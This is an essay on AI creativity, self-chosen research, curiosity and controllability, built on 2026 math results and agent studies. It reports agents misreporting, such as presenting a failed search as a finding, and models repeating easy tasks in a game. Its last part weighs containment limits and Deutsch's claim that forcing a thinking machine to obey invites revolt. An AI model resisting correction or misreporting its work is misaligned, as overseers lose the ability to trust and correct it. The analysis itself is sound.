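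*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days after it appeared. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it had posed. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The company says that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model. That seems right, though the company's claim affects how much credit the model deserves for working alone, not whether the theorems are true.

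The larger claims are in different states:

- **Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down, with a vortex that spins ever faster until its speed becomes infinite. The proof passed Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two.
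- **Yang–Mills.** OpenAI says its model proved that the theory physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted this on 10 November after checking the Lean code, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet shared.
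- **The Riemann hypothesis.** In late November Anthropic announced a proof made with the help of AI, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports from the Guardian. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and experts are still trying to understand it. Deutsch had said that a proof of this by such systems would show that he was wrong about them.

### What mathematicians find in the proofs

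Most mathematicians who have commented on particular proofs describe them as very skilled uses of known tools. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games whose players share quantum entanglement, but left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen reports that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes that paper's limits with tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

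The most instructive result in OpenAI's October release, on prime numbers, suggests that work can be worth a Fields Medal and still contain little that is conceptually new. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip, whereas OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues rate its originality as "nothing much",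 with a question mark. The paper presenting the result proves a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

The unit distance proof from May is the strongest candidate for a surprising idea. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result. In Boden's terms this is combining, but of a kind that experts had not achieved in eighty years of work.

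That quick reuse also fits the learnability condition, which many of the later proofs may not meet. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complains that the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compares two results by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who works with AI. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can run a system of polynomial formulas backwards. Mathematicians soon understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. A month later he presented enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, with no indication of how anyone had achieved it. If the observer is a human mathematician, only the July result clearly counts as something new to learn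 from, though the other may count once somebody has worked out what it contains.

### A dispute over whose idea it was

Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described his own progress with Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher later suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. But OpenAI says it launched its agents after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even with no hint of what the solution was, it would have helped to know that one was within reach.

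Credit could be even harder to settle in a laboratory science than in mathematics, where an open problem has a public history and people know roughly what was missing. Suppose biologists discussed their unpublished findings about an enzyme with a language model, and an explanation of how the enzyme works came out of the conversations. Part of the discovery would have been in the model's input. The model could still have added something, such as a connection the biologists had missed, but checking this would require comparing their notes from before the conversations with what the model wrote.

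### Why different models give the same answers

Most of the evidence that current systems don't produce new ideas comes from questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests to chatbots and studied how more than 70 language models answer such requests. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or, less often, time as a weaver. Over a wider set of questions, they scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, and pairs from different companies' models averaged between 71% and 82%.

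People asked for a metaphor about time would also mention rivers, but fifty of them would hardly be as uniform as this, because they have read and lived through different things. Developers train their models on much the same text and then on ratings that reward what most people like, so it is not surprising that the models converge. The result concerns a model's quick first answers to ordinary requests. Astra's work was more varied when it had hours to spend and its answers had to pass a checker. It disproved the network-colouring conjecture six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the disproofs contain three distinct arguments.

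In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues looked for a cause in how models learn. They built small artificial tasks based on Boden's ideas of combining and exploring. In one, a network sees many pairs of items that share a parent, each pair followed by the parent's name, and must then produce new pairs. This is a little like inventing a pun, which requires thinking of the double meaning before writing the sentence. A network trained to predict one token at a time sees the two items first and learns to name the parent afterwards, so it gets little practice in choosing a parent and then producing items that share it.

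The researchers scored each network by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Networks trained to predict several tokens together did better than networks trained to predict only the next token. Adding a random string to the input also helped, often as much as the usual method of picking each output token at random. The networks were small (the largest, Google's Gemma, had two billion parameters), and the tests did not include reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme before starting the line, so next-token training doesn't always prevent planning. The study is better evidence that next-token training produces original output inefficiently than that it can't produce any.

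### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write a proposal for a new project, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 on a ten-point scale for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

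This result seems to clearly favor the model, with two reservations. The human researchers mostly said that the idea they submitted was about average for them, and the model had to generate 4,000 ideas on each topic to get about 200 that weren't near-duplicates. Readers can also mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked experts to look for sources behind 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals contained methods copied or heavily borrowed from earlier papers.

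In the 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from both groups to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. An idea that sounds original on one page may depend on a step nobody can carry out, or turn out to be an old method once someone fills in the details.

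The comparison covered only 43 projects, and all of the ideas came from a model released in 2024, so we can't use it to predict how Astra would do. It shows that a reader's first impression of novelty is poor evidence. Lean removes much of this problem in mathematics, because an idea that can't be carried out never becomes a proof.

### Whether recombining counts as creating

Critics often object to such results that the machine has only recombined what people wrote, but taken literally, this objection would also rule out most human discoveries. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s by proving part of a conjecture about elliptic curves. Others had made the conjecture, and Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had connected it to Fermat's theorem. Wiles also used methods that others had developed. Nobody says he only recombined this earlier work, because the combination was extremely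 hard to find and the parts did not fit until he changed them.

The critics may mean that great discoveries, unlike Wiles's, introduce something that no combination of old ideas contained. Georg Cantor's work on infinity is one of the best candidates, but it drew on an idea from Galileo. In 1638 Galileo pointed out that every whole number can be paired with its square, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9, without running out of either. Since there seem to be fewer squares than numbers, he concluded that "more" and "fewer" don't apply to infinite collections. In the 1870s Cantor instead defined two collections as "the same size" if their members can be paired in this way. He then proved that the whole numbers can't be paired with the points on a line, so some infinities are larger than others.

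Every part of Cantor's idea was available to Galileo, but mathematicians had assumed that a whole must be larger than any of its parts. Cantor gave up that rule for infinite collections because of what he could do without it. So "recombination is not creation" is the wrong distinction, because someone may transform a field using only old ideas if they change what the field counts as making sense.

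### What would count as a transformation

Lean can't directly reward a change of that kind. A benchmark of open problems fixes each statement and its definitions in advance, and accepts only a proof of the statement or its negation. An answer that the question rests on a bad concept would score zero. The 2026 results are strong evidence that current systems explore and combine ideas at the level of leading mathematicians, but they could hardly have shown transformation even if the systems were capable of it.

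A result would count if a system introduced a concept that let researchers ask questions they previously could not state, and if they then adopted it because it was useful. A practical way to check is to look at definitions. The conclusion of the zeta result needs only definitions that were already in Lean's mathematical library. If mathematicians start importing a definition that first appeared in a model's proof, and build theories on it that are unrelated to the original problem, the model will have changed the field's concepts. It could take ten years to be sure, as it often does with people's ideas. The techniques from the unit distance proof have spread furthest so far, but they are new uses of an existing branch of mathematics.

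Physics may provide an earlier test. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint that proposes a new approach to quantum gravity and reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has pointed to problems the AI introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt. Even if the theory holds up, somebody would have to go through those tokens to find out whether its central concept came from Chandrasekaran or from Astra.

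## Whether current systems choose their own problems

People chose the mathematical problems that OpenAI's models solved, so the proofs can't show whether a system would find a problem of its own, even if they contain new ideas.

People use "choosing a problem" for several activities, which differ in how much someone else has already decided. One is ranking options under a given goal. If a clinic's manager asks for the best ways to shorten the wait, and a program ranks text reminders above a second receptionist, the manager's goal has already determined what "best" means. Another is reframing a badly posed problem. Suppose the manager asks which doctor is slowest. A colleague notices that the hardest cases all go to the most experienced doctor, which makes the raw times misleading, so she asks how long each doctor takes with similar patients. She has changed the question but kept the manager's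 purpose. A third is deciding what is worth asking. A nurse with a free afternoon does this when she starts to wonder why hardly anyone comes from the estate across the river, because nobody gave her a purpose that made this question better than others.

A machine told to "improve care" might arrive at the nurse's question by ranking, so we need to know its instructions to tell which of these it has done.

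### Having a feature and displaying it

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that intelligence consists in the activity of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished answer is only a trace of it. (They use "intelligence" broadly enough to cover much of what Deutsch calls thinking.) They describe the activity by seven features:

- making many attempts and revising those that fail
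- returning to the same material on different occasions and reworking it
- staying with uncertainty, which includes noticing that a problem is badly posed
- letting the material, such as a proof or a set of data, change the course of the work
- judging which problems are worth investigating and which moves look promising
- answering to other people, who may challenge how one has framed the problem
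- changing through the work, as a student slowly becomes a scientist

A system has a feature if it carries out the process involved, and only displays the feature if its output looks as though it does. In multi-agent debate, for example, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. The transcript reads like an argument, but Richardson and colleagues cite studies in which a round of debate did not change the copies' average belief, so a simple majority vote would have done about as well.

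The researchers rated nine kinds of AI agent on the seven features. All nine carry out trial and revision, at least on hard tasks. Eight show no sign of judging which problems are worth investigating. The ninth kind, systems that automate research, only appear to do so, because they rank hypotheses by criteria fixed in advance, under an objective that a person supplied. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some of the rules behind them are strict. For example, returning to a problem doesn't count if the agent relies on notes it reads back, but a historian who rereads her notes because she has forgotten what she found ten years ago is still continuing her own research.

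Their proposed test for reframing gives a solver a problem that sounds as if it has one answer but lacks the information needed to reach it. The tester scores whether the solver notices, considers other ways to frame the problem and holds off from a confident answer. People can fail this too. In 1979 French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out an age from the numbers. (A language model has probably read about the captain many times, so a fair test needs new problems.)

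Richardson and colleagues have not run the test, and their theoretical paper reports no data. They mention existing benchmarks for parts of the test, such as whether an agent knows when to decline a task, but say nobody has used these to compare people with machines. The closest evidence they cite is that coding agents given vague instructions mostly assume one interpretation without saying they chose it.

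### Two research projects and two rejections

Research also requires reframing the problem, usually after the first ideas have failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

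David Africa and colleagues asked whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality by adjusting its parameters separately for each trait. Viet Nguyen and colleagues asked for an alarm that goes off when new data have made a certain kind of prediction model much less accurate.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and they produced complete papers. Africa and Nguyen both thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But on a scale from 1 to 6, Africa gave his paper a 2 and Nguyen gave his a 1.

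Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose". He also called its method "potentially circular", because it trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait. In the other paper, the agent tried a few internal signals from the prediction model, found that none worked as an alarm and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Africa and Nguyen both found the writing very hard to follow.

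The agents' logs show how this happened. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. The agent working on the alarm did change its question, from how to build one to whether one could exist, but this was a bad reframing because it presented a failure as a finding without the evidence to support it. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they had demanded a paper and given the agents no way to decline. Richardson and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for reframing problems. Rewarding this well would require distinguishing better questions from more convenient ones, a judgement the agents lacked.

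Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. It found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes.

The rejections alone are weak evidence. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, the graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they already had their own answers to the questions. The core team also says it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence than the scores, because anyone can check the published reviews. The reviews suggest that agents of mid-2026 had good first ideas but recovered badly when those ideas failed. But two questions are a very small sample, and neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra was tested.

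Kirgis and colleagues left the choice of question to people, and so does OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. "People still set our research priorities," the company wrote, and people also judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI had commercial reasons to claim more, so the statement is credible. But it describes how OpenAI divides the work, and a company might keep such decisions for its staff even if a model could make them well. OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents write. That is weak evidence, because a decision to study something can take one sentence, while the code for the study can take thousands of lines.

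### Rewarding a machine for learning

A different line of research gives a system no task and rewards it for finding things out. As Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, recount, early versions rewarded surprise, which they measured by how badly the system had predicted what it saw. Later ones rewarded learning progress:

reward = prediction error before − prediction error after

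Suppose a robot spends an hour on each of three things in a room, guessing what each will do next. The numbers are invented.

| What it watches | Wrong guesses at first | Wrong guesses after an hour | Reward for surprise, after an hour | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A television showing static | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| A panel of unfamiliar switches | 50% | 10% | 10 | 40 |

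A robot rewarded for surprise will keep watching a television showing unpredictable images indefinitely. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it will practice with the switches and stop once it has mastered them.

Researchers call a system autotelic if it sets its own goals. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes agents that choose goals without external rewards and move from easy goals to harder ones. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) does not count an agent that only follows instructions as truly autotelic, a standard that would exclude chatbots in most of their uses. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) adds a language model to such an agent to suggest new goals and supply rewards for reaching them. This makes the goals more varied and more like human ones, though partly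 because the language model learned from what people have written about their own goals.

Amayuelas and colleagues deny that today's language-model agents are curious. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, prefers actions it expects to learn from and keeps what it learned after the text is out of view. Open-ended curiosity also requires choosing what to investigate. Of the systems they discuss, AutoDiscovery comes closest because it picks its own questions without a research goal, but people supply the data it asks about. The demand that learning must last seems too strict, since Henry Molaison, who had severe amnesia, could presumably be curious about a crossword clue he would soon forget. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.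 To test for it, they propose offering an agent two equally useful actions and seeing whether it takes the more informative one.

Other researchers leave agents alone and observe what they do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) told agents to "do what you want" and found habits that differed between models but stayed stable from run to run. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents in public-service scenarios received files to look at but no definite task. They spent 84.1% of their turns exploring, and about a third of that exploring was rereading files. Only 18.7% of these runs produced a piece of work or a task the agent had chosen. With an explicit task, 86% of runs produced something, but in half of them the agent never opened the files about the subject. This is some evidence that the agents lack questions of their own. But developers train such models to wait for requests, and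 a new temporary worker left without instructions might also reread the files.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared models with 175 people in a game where the player chooses one of six potions, guesses its ingredients in order and finds out whether the guess was right. After 144 turns, the player takes an unannounced test on every potion for no extra pay. People got 40% of their potions right during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores fell in the test because they had mostly kept making an easy potion after learning its recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and learned nearly all the recipes.

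Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking", which is a rather harsh label because nobody told the models to learn all six recipes. Still, people could also have repeated an easy potion, and most explored instead. The models were from 2025, and the exception shows that a language model can explore this way.

### Whether curiosity is one more fixed goal

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in all these curiosity methods, engineers still design the signal that defines progress. The robot with the switches picks its own activities, but it can't question whether learning progress is worth having. Agents directed by prompts are also limited by what people give them. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts that an agent's goals stay within the limits of its instructions, even ones as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". It aims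 only for agents that appear to choose freely.

The writer Venkatesh Rao gives the best reason to think this matters less than it seems. In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, he contrasts functional intelligence, which is thinking in order to get something and stopping once you have it, with autotelic intelligence, which is thinking for the enjoyment of it. His functional example is a sea creature that uses its brain to find a rock, attaches itself and then eats the brain. Curiosity, he writes, is "an appetite rather than an objective", so it can be satisfied for a while but never finished. Evolution probably favoured curious monkeys because their discoveries helped their relatives survive, but a monkey explores because it likes exploring. Similarly, if an engineer makes a machine curious for commercial reasons, the machine need not explore for those reasons.

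The drive to explore is still fixed, but people don't choose to be born curious either. Human curiosity differs in other ways. A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction error could keep collecting reward by memorising a telephone directory, which most people would find unbearable. Schmidhuber's later version rewards finding a shorter description of what the system has seen, so it gives little reward for memorising a list. It would still reward finding any regularity, however trivial.

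People also weigh their curiosity against other things they care about. Someone may leave a friend's diary unread, and a physicist may drop an absorbing problem because the answer would help to build a weapon. A built-in drive for novelty is a fixed goal, as ours is. A system whose only drive is learning progress differs from us because it has nothing to weigh against that drive. Engineers could add other drives, though Amayuelas and colleagues list the balance between curiosity and an agent's assigned task as an unsolved problem.

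Rao suggests telling the two kinds of intelligence apart by the surroundings they arrange, since functional thinkers want useful people and predictable places, while autotelic ones want to be surprised. Offering a machine the same choice would not show that it is autotelic, because the robot with the switches would choose surprise, and Rao's definition requires enjoying it too.

### What would show that something matters to a system

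Arendt tied thinking to meaning, but a system might pick excellent questions without caring about the answers. If something matters to a system, we should expect the system to keep track of it without being asked, and to give up something else for it.

Suppose an agent's only job is to confirm a clinic's appointments, and it loses points for every extra message. One patient has answered three confirmations by asking whether her biopsy result is back. Researchers could test whether the agent tries to find out, then change one detail at a time. They could replace the patient with a customer asking about a parcel and see whether the agent makes as much effort. They could also remove every mention of fear, leaving only facts that suggest it. If the agent stopped trying to help when the wording changed, or when it had reason to believe that nobody would read the log, that would be evidence against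 it caring about the patient.

Success would be harder to interpret, because developers train models to be considerate. To tell a trained habit from real concern, researchers would need a case where the two lead to different actions. If the habit is to send reassurance, they could make the biopsy result bad, so that reassurance would mislead the patient, and see whether the agent withholds it. Withholding it would still show only that the agent's behaviour follows her interests closely, not that it feels anything about them.

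The existing evidence is mixed. In the potion game, people put effort into recipes that earned them nothing, which suggests they placed some value on knowing the recipes, and Gemini did much the same. Kirgis and colleagues' two main agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, while their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers. A researcher who cared about the result would probably have carried on. But the agents were bad at judging time, and GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget in just over two days.

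Asking the system would be much easier, but it learned to talk about caring, as it did about thinking, from human writing, and developers also train how it talks about itself. Its accounts of its own workings are unreliable even on neutral subjects. Claude, for example, said it had carried the one when adding two numbers, though it had not. Richardson and colleagues cite studies in which larger models' written reasoning was sometimes less faithful than smaller models'. They also warn that grading the reasoning can teach a model to keep misbehaving without mentioning it there. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* found that models were biased when they assessed what they and other models did without an assigned task.

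People misreport their motives too, but we can usually compare what they say with years of what they do. Researchers could similarly test whether a model's statement that the patient's fear matters to it predicts what it does in new situations. They could also look for the internal state that goes with the statement and suppress it, as Anthropic's researchers did with words such as "honest". If the model then stopped looking for the biopsy result but still said it was worried about the patient, they would have good reason to disregard the statement.

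## Whether a machine that thinks could be controlled

If a machine chose its own questions and cared about the answers, could people still decide what it does, limit it, correct it and stop it? Deutsch, who says a program thinks only if it can create explanations, claims that nobody can prove from a thinking program's starting state what it will never think. His moral claim is that a thinking program is a person, so forcing it to obey is slavery and invites revolt. The two claims need separate arguments, because a very predictable person still has a right not to be a slave, and a program can be unpredictable without being a person.

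### Why no program can check all the others

Computer scientists have proved something like Deutsch's claim about prediction, which he doesn't prove himself. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would stay contained.

Imagine a checker called Harm. It takes any program, together with the input that program will receive, and always works out in a finite time whether running the program will hurt anyone. It is never wrong. Now take a program T that only does arithmetic. T goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Then write a second program, HaltHarm:

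1. Run T.
2. When T has stopped, wipe the hospital's patient records.

The first step can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm only if T stops. Harm's output for HaltHarm would therefore also show whether T ever stops, a question mathematicians could not answer for more than two centuries. The same argument works for any other program in place of T, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.

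Turing showed that no program can do that. In a common modern version of the proof, we suppose that a program called Halt can, and use it to write another called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halt outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs no, Contrary stops. Given its own text, Contrary does the opposite of what Halt's output says it will do, so neither Halt nor Harm can exist.

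Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input. Guaranteeing that the machine is safe would then require a guarantee for every program.

### What the theorem leaves open

HaltHarm is two lines long and doesn't think, so the theorem covers very simple programs too. An early version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), discusses machines that are almost as simple. They read and write marks on a tape, and one with five internal states and two kinds of mark needs only ten instructions. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one of this size in 1989 that takes 47,176,870 steps before it stops. About forty others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did.

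In 2024 an online collaboration proved, with a computer checking each step, that every five-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape either stops by step 47,176,870 or never stops. There are nearly 17 trillion such machines, and the hardest cases needed individual proofs. No general method can determine whether any given machine will stop, but people can still prove things about particular machines.

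*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mainly argues that some programs can be shown to be safe even though no procedure can check every program for safety. For example, a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Deutsch would object that a thinker must be able to consider any idea. But a thinker can consider an idea without acting on it, just as a virologist can work out how a virus would spread without releasing one.

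The theorem also rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A more cautious checker could approve the programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others. It would reject many harmless programs, just as compilers for some programming languages reject programs that would have run correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even the best checker would have at least a small error rate, but a hospital could use a checker whose only errors were rejecting harmless programs. This approach, like the theorem, assumes that somebody can define harm precisely. In practice, the checker might reject every program worth running. Proofs of harmlessness have worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but it is far harder to prove anything about a network with billions of parameters.

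The halting problem concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. One can check whether a program does harm in its first million steps by simulating those steps. A real computer has limited memory, so without new input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Waiting for it to do so is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real machines are hard to check because of their size and the complexity of their surroundings, and undecidability adds little to that difficulty.

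Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no general method can detect a property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input, unless all programs have that property or none do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence also depends on speed, since ChatGPT would have seemed much less intelligent if it had taken a year to reply. Harm seems to depend on speed too, because a correct warning about a failing heart is no use if it comes a week late. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a general method could detect either property. Fox doesn't conclude that one could, and he proves that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable.

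### Whether thinkers are harder to predict

Deutsch gives a better argument in *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO. He says nobody can specify beforehand how an AGI will behave, "because if you could specify it, you'd already have the answer". Anyone who had predicted in 1904 exactly what Einstein would think in 1905 would have discovered special relativity first. This argument is about new knowledge and doesn't depend on the halting problem.

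The argument is sound, but it also applies to systems that Deutsch would not call thinkers. For example, nobody could have predicted the details of GPT-6 Astra's answer to Erdős's question about sums without already having the answer. Much about a thinker is also predictable. Einstein's friends couldn't foresee relativity, but they knew him well enough to be confident that he wouldn't harm them.

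A system that revises its own aims is probably harder to predict than one with a fixed goal. But this is a difference of degree, since even a network trained on a fixed reward may not pursue that reward. Neither argument about prediction shows a difference in kind between systems that think and other software.

People also control one another without proofs of this kind. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca himself asks whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. That isn't possible, but hospitals still limit the risk from their staff. Nobody has proved what an anaesthetist will never think, so the hospital counts the ampoules, requires a second signature and can suspend her. These measures limit what she does, whatever she is thinking. They sometimes fail, and they would fail more often against someone much cleverer than her supervisors. That is a good reason to worry about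 very capable machines, whether or not anyone can prove in advance what they will think.

### Deutsch's case for rights

Deutsch thinks it would be as wrong to create an AGI that can't help playing chess as to raise a child who can't choose a path in life. Such a person would be entitled to rebel, he says, and sooner or later some would. His remedy is to give thinking machines full human rights and the same membership of the culture as people. He doesn't apply this to existing AI. He sees nothing immoral in giving Siri humiliating tasks, and he told TNO that an AI must be obedient.

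Deutsch also expects the law to apply to thinking machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that nobody could punish a robot, because it could keep copies of itself. Deutsch replies that the original would have to share its hardware with any running copy, so courts could punish a criminal machine with fines.

Deutsch's case is weakest where he moves from thinking to rights. He argues that we can't understand any thinker without concepts such as culture, creativity and morality, and that this justifies calling all thinkers people. But we might need those concepts to describe a machine that feels nothing, and it is hard to say whom we would wrong by enslaving such a machine. Deutsch could answer that things can go well or badly for anyone who has aims, even without feelings. Some philosophers would agree, but he doesn't argue for this in his essay.

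His prediction of revolt doesn't fit well with his account of prehistory. He believes that for hundreds of thousands of years, people had brains as capable of thinking as ours, but their societies brought them up so oppressively that hardly anyone wanted to try something new. If he is right, coercion can work for a very long time. But those societies were bad at solving unexpected problems. Developers who forced a thinker to obey might likewise get a docile machine that no longer did what they had built it for. This seems a better argument against forced obedience than the threat of revolt.

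### Shaping values and forcing obedience

Someone who rejects slavery may still want to choose what a new mind will care about. Parents who teach a small child to be kind aren't overriding a considered view, because the child doesn't have one yet. Developers who give a network its values during training may be doing much the same, but retraining a finished mind against its objections would be coercion. Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child and expects a thinker raised among decent people to turn out reasonably well, so his remedy depends partly on shaping its values.

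Breeding provides some encouraging evidence. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that people bred friendly dogs from wolves and tame foxes in only 30 generations. Evolution had not selected the original animals to suit us, but they responded well to later shaping. Breeding also changed the foxes' disposition, so a fox born tame has no urge to bite that it must suppress. Other attempts to shape living things went badly. An effort to increase honey production, for example, led to "killer bees".

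However, foxes don't think in Deutsch's sense, and most people would be appalled by a programme to breed docile humans, even if nobody in it ever had to obey an order. So shaping a mind before it exists can still be harmful. A better test is whether the finished mind can examine its values and reject them, as someone brought up to be honest can ask what is good about honesty. The machine that can't help playing chess fails this test because it can't question chess in the same way.

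Ecoffet and colleagues see great value in this freedom. Reason first helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people later used it to question their own desires, and the researchers credit this questioning with nearly everything of moral worth. A machine with the same freedom could reject the values its makers had chosen, so shaping of this kind lets them influence its values but not guarantee them. Minds that reason well may tend to agree on moral truths if such truths exist independently of what anyone believes, but philosophers have never settled whether they do.

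### Dangers that rights would not remove

A thinking machine could be dangerous even if people treated it well. Deutsch accepts that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that some will be criminals. But he thinks members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence. He also argues that machines would have no special advantage, because people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

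That reply depends heavily on timing. Anyone with enough money can now speed up a program by renting more processors, but there is no way yet to buy a faster brain. Until that changes, a machine with full rights might think far faster than the people around it. Rights would also remove only one motive for conflict, resentment at being enslaved. A free machine might still want the same land or electricity as its neighbours, or, if the orthogonality thesis is right, almost anything else.

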